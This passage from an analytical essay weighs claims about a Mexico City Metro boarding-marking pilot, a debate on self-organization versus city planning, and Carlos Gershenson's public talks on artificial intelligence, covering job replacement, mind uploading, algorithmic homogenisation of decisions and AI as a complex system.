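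The best-known result, three extra trains or 5,000 extra passengers in four peak hours, is a calculation. Carreón Vázquez multiplied a saving of 4 seconds per train by 100 trains to get 400 seconds. At one train every 2 minutes 20 seconds, that leaves room for about three more trains, each carrying 1,700 people. He wrote that these trains *could* run, but the UNAM bulletin says the time gained equals three trains, which readers could easily take to mean that the extra trains ran. The calculation also assumes that time saved at Balderas becomes capacity for the whole line, but a train that leaves Balderas sooner may wait outside the next crowded station.

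Other reports claimed more. In *El usuario como protagonista en el transporte público*, Gamiño González (2017) turns the 15 per cent into a cut in travel time. In *Nueva propuesta para agilizar el Metro*, Saavedra (2018) says that passenger flow improved by at least 15 per cent at 14 stations, though the thesis has measurements only from Balderas.

By May 2018 the markings had spread to 15 stations, according to both the bulletin and Romero (2018), in *Se aplica con éxito el programa puma del STC Metro*. Their lists contain 11 names, which add up to 15 only if one counts a station such as Balderas once for each line where it had markings.

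Carreón Vázquez wrote that most passengers were still using the markings a year after the pilot. A major reconstruction of Line 1 began in July 2022, according to El Cronista's *La Línea 1 del Metro CDMX abrirá dos importantes estaciones*, and the city's mobility ministry, SEMOVI, announced that the stretch from Balderas to Observatorio would close from 9 November 2023. El Cronista's *Vuelve la Línea 1 completa* later listed Balderas among the stations of the restored line, but it is not known whether the original markings were restored too.

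### Did the passengers organize themselves?

Gershenson's lesson for the public is that one can change the rules of the game without changing the players. Metro passengers used to get on by pushing, but under the new rule they boarded in the order they had arrived. The surprise, he told Saavedra, was that nobody had to bring in Japanese or German passengers.

This fits the first days of the pilot well, since the same commuters behaved differently almost at once. It fits the following year less well, because passengers began to queue at Zapata on Line 12 before the station had any markings, and Gershenson reported the same at Ermita. Passengers had brought the habit with them, so the markings seem to have changed the users as well as the rules.

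Gershenson's test for self-organization is that behaviour comes mainly from interactions among the parts. The clear space in front of the doors fails this test, because a designer drew it on the floor and officials told people to respect it. The queues fit much better, because nobody planned them and Carreón Vázquez saw passengers imitating one another. The queues at unmarked stations are the strongest case, since passengers there had no floor markings to follow.

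In the 2019 paper, Gershenson uses a better term for the whole project, "guided self-organization", which means steering a system's own dynamics towards a desired result. He calls the signs "mediators", things that reduce conflict between the parts of a system, as traffic rules do. "Guided self-organization" is accurate but broad, since he also counts Singapore's variable road charges as self-organization, although an authority sets them.

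### Planning a city

Rodrigo Díaz, an architect and then the city's undersecretary for mobility planning, challenged Gershenson on this at UNAM's El Aleph festival on 24 May 2019. He said public transport can't be only self-organizing and first needs adequate infrastructure, staggered timetables and coordination between systems. Díaz also denied that Mexico City lacked planning, saying it had plans for everything but no workable way to carry them out. Gershenson replied that planning doesn't let anyone predict the future, and that if one changes the interactions instead, the system adapts by itself when the problem changes.

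They disagree less than this suggests. In his 2017 talk, Gershenson named eight factors that determine mobility, including infrastructure, timetables, planning and regulation. He also held, in Colchado Flores's paraphrase, that technology should adapt to a city's needs, not the reverse. In the 2019 paper, he accepts central control for simpler problems.

The Metro project itself supports Díaz. The markings work only if the doors open in front of them, and many trains had worn brakes. When a train stopped in the wrong place, the queues had to move and broke up. Carreón Vázquez advised maintaining the brakes.

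## What he tells the public about artificial intelligence

Gershenson gave a talk on artificial intelligence in 2018, at the same festival where the debate with Díaz took place a year later. He began with the field's name, which John McCarthy and other scientists coined in 1956 for the study of how computers could imitate human logic. He thought people should first decide how intelligent human behaviour is, and how intelligent any other behaviour could be. People keep changing the standard for intelligence. Chess seemed to require it until a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and then many decided that chess was only calculation.

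He granted that machines had long been beating people at chess and other things, but said we were still far from a machine that could replace a person. Gamiño González's report gives Gershenson's reasons, most with a short quotation.

### A car that can't ride a motorcycle

His first reason was that engineers build AI for one domain at a time. He said that autonomous cars exist, but "an autonomous car cannot ride a motorcycle". In Gamiño González's summary, replacing a human being would therefore take an endless number of machines with different skills.

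That was a fair description of AI in 2018, when a chess program couldn't translate a letter. It is no longer true of work done with words, symbols and code. General-purpose models now write software, prove theorems and decode historical ciphers, without a separate system for each task. Gershenson gave the talk four and a half years before ChatGPT, so we can't assume he still holds this view.

The motorcycle is a harder case, because none of those achievements required a body. A rider has to balance, lean into bends and notice when the road is wet, and a mistake in practice means a fall, not just a failed line of code. A model could help an engineer write the control program, but somebody would still have to build the machine and test it on a road. Progress in mathematics is little help in predicting how soon the machine will work.

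Even a machine with every human skill would not replace a whole person. A child who loses her mother loses more than someone who cooked and helped with homework. But people who worry about being replaced are usually thinking of their jobs, and the argument was weak on jobs even in 2018. A driverless taxi can take a taxi driver's job without being able to ride a motorcycle, and a warehouse can buy one machine to lift boxes and another to read labels. Gamiño González herself says that machines have already replaced people in specific tasks in some industries.

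### Fish and mammals

Gershenson's second reason was that machines and people do complementary things, so seeing them as competitors is a mistake. He compared this to imagining a competition between fish and mammals, and said that "in general we can coexist".

Fish and mammals sometimes compete, as when seals and cod hunt the same small fish, but they coexist mostly because they live in different ways. The dispute about artificial intelligence is over whether people and machines will go on doing different things. Machines can also take on new roles much faster than a species can, because a software company can add new abilities to a product every few months.

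Whether a machine complements people has little to do with how general it is. Automatic lifts do only one thing, and they eliminated the job of lift operator almost everywhere. A general-purpose model may leave a translator as busy as before. Suppose she can translate ten pages a day by herself or correct thirty pages of a model's drafts. If translation gets cheaper and customers order three times as much, there is still work for every translator. If they order only twice as much, a third of the translators are no longer needed, even though the model complements the work of those who remain. If customers accept the drafts uncorrected, the model no longer complements any translator's work.

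He ended the talk by saying he was optimistic because "the machines we create increase our capabilities", and that "we are developing a symbiosis". But "our" covers both the people who use a machine and the people it replaces. An excavator greatly increases what its driver can do, but it also replaces a crew of people with shovels, and whether they gain depends on what work they find next. The demand for AI experts that Gershenson mentioned to El Universal helps only people who can become experts. His optimism is also a forecast about a changing system, and he elsewhere warns people not to rely on such forecasts.

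UNAM's coordinator of scientific research, María Soledad Funes Argüello, made a similar point in El Universal's *Proyecto UNAM* (2025), saying that the university sees AI as a tool to enhance human intelligence, not to replace it. This describes UNAM's own intentions, which an employer trying to cut costs may not share.

### Uploaded minds and machine rights

Gershenson also considered whether a human mind could be moved into a machine, as happens in the film *Transcendence*. He objected that "we know very little about the brain". According to Gamiño González, this rules out downloading a mind onto anything other than a human body.

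In *¿Cómo hablar de complejidad?*, Gershenson (2013) had already applied his argument about interactions to the mind, saying that we can't understand it from the properties of neurons alone. A scan that recorded every neuron but not the connections would therefore miss most of what we need to understand the mind.

Copying something requires knowing which of its features matter, even if you don't understand the whole. A photocopier can reproduce a page in a language that nobody in the office reads because its designer knew that only the marks on the paper mattered. Nobody yet knows which features of a brain a copy would have to preserve. Copying the connections and their strengths may be enough, or the copy may also need the chemistry inside each cell. Gershenson is right that this is a serious obstacle, but "rules out" is too strong because further research could change this.

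Gamiño González adds that because we don't understand the brain, a machine is less likely to have a mind of its own and think as people do. That may be so, but it is little evidence about whether machines will replace people. Engineers built aeroplanes without copying a bird's muscles, and language models learned to write from text without anyone first copying a brain. An employer can use such a model without knowing whether it has a mind.

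There is only one sentence of summary on rights, and "rights" is the only word in it that is in quotation marks. According to that sentence, machines might demand rights if a machine came to matter as much as a human. The meaning of "matter" is unclear. A power station matters more to a city than any one resident does, but nobody thinks it has rights. People who defend animal rights usually argue that animals can suffer, and the same test could apply to machines. A demand alone wouldn't do much to show that a machine should have rights, because anyone can write a program that displays the words "I demand my rights".

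### Better decisions, but fewer kinds

In the talk, Gershenson also warned about the effect on society of leaving decisions to mobile devices run by algorithms, a warning Gamiño González paraphrases without quoting him. People's decisions become less diverse, although they are believed to be better because machines can process large amounts of data. She doesn't make clear whether he shared that belief or was only reporting it.

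This deserves more attention than the fish and mammals, because both effects can happen at once. Suppose a hundred people estimate next year's price of a tonne of maize, and each is typically wrong by 100 pesos. If their errors are independent, the high guesses largely cancel the low ones, and the average is typically wrong by only about 10 pesos. If they all use the same app, which is typically wrong by 30 pesos, each person's estimate is much better than before, but the average is also typically wrong by 30 pesos, because their errors are identical and don't cancel. The loss would be smaller in practice, because real people read the same newspapers and their errors are never fully independent.

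In hiring, the harm falls on individuals. If five companies each wrongly reject one good applicant in five, independently of one another, the chance that all five reject a given good applicant is about one in 3,000. If all five buy the same program, and it wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten, each company makes half as many mistakes, but all five reject the same tenth of good applicants.

Gershenson's account of adaptation suggests another reason to value diversity. Some ants wander off the main scent trail, and they may already have found more food by the time the current supply runs out, though their wandering looks wasteful until then. If every driver in a city followed the same app and it sent them all towards a closed bridge, there could be no one who had already found another route.

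Less diversity isn't always a loss, though. Pharmacists, for example, should agree on the dose of a medicine. Algorithms can also increase variety, for instance by recommending a book that no local shop stocks. These calculations show only that better individual decisions can produce a worse collective result. How often this happens depends on how many people use the same system, how closely they follow it, and whether it gives them all the same answer.

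Chatbots extend the problem from choosing a route to writing and giving advice. Sánchez Ascencio (2024), in *La Inteligencia Artificial, ¿también es un sistema complejo?*, cites María Dolores Sánchez, a specialist in procedural law at the University of Seville, who warns that ChatGPT's answers may reflect racial, gender or cultural prejudices in the text it learned from. Such prejudice in a widely used model could affect people in thousands of offices, rather than only those who come to one prejudiced clerk's office. Someone who sought a second opinion might also get it from the same model.

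### Is AI itself a complex system?

Gershenson told his audience that AI serves not only to build things "but also to try to understand ourselves". José Negrete Martínez, a pioneer of AI in Mexico, had likewise held that trying to imitate the human mind would show people how it works. It sometimes does, as when programmers who tried to make computers see found out how hard it is to recognise a cup from an unfamiliar angle, which people do without noticing. But a machine can also succeed without teaching us much about ourselves. Chess computers, for example, examine millions of positions a second, which no grandmaster does.

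People succeeded in building language models without knowing in detail how the models work, so they now have the models to understand as well. José Luis Mateos, a physicist at C3, where Gershenson had also worked, discussed this in a talk there on 5 March 2024. He said that just as it is interesting to know how the brain works, we need to understand AI "as an emergent property", one that arises from the parts together and that nobody could predict from the parts alone. He proposed studying AI as a complex system.

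Part of his case was that artificial neurons are non-linear, meaning that their output isn't proportional to their input. For example, suppose a neuron produces no output until its inputs add up to 0.5. Two inputs of 0.4 each have no effect alone, but together they make 0.8 and the neuron responds, so the effect of one input depends on the other. If every neuron responded in simple proportion, a network with a hundred layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't.

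A language model is clearly complex by Gershenson's definition, since studying its neurons one at a time won't reveal what it can do. It is less clear whether the model is self-organizing. No engineer decides what each neuron will do, but a training procedure adjusts the connections from outside to reduce the model's errors. As with the city and its planning office, the answer depends on how one reads "mainly".

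Sánchez Ascencio's account of the talk also uses "emergent" in a second sense, to compare small models with large ones. She describes ChatGPT as a phase transition, a sudden change like water freezing, which nobody would have foreseen by examining smaller systems. She then presents large language models as a later stage, but ChatGPT already ran on one.

Critics of this idea reply that a sudden jump may come from how researchers score the test. Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right half the time solves the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 per cent per step it succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 90 per cent of the time. The skill at each step may have improved gradually even though the score for the whole task jumps. This doesn't affect Mateos's point about neurons, but it weakens the comparison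 with freezing.

Mateos also asked whether even larger models could do more. Later models can, although their developers changed the training methods as well as the size. He expected ChatGPT and people's use of it to change gradually, but the models, at least, have changed faster than that.

Luis Pineda, Gershenson's former colleague at IIMAS, described the same technology more plainly in a 2023 talk. According to C3-UNAM, he said that the basic idea of a language model is to predict the language it will produce from the language it has observed. This is compatible with Mateos's description, because a simple rule can have unexpected results. Rule 110, for example, takes only eight digits to write down but produces patterns that nobody would guess from the digits.

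They differ more over what people should do about it. Mateos wanted several disciplines to study the models, and thought understanding them would take time. Pineda said the only long-term solution was "a much more educated and much more critical society".
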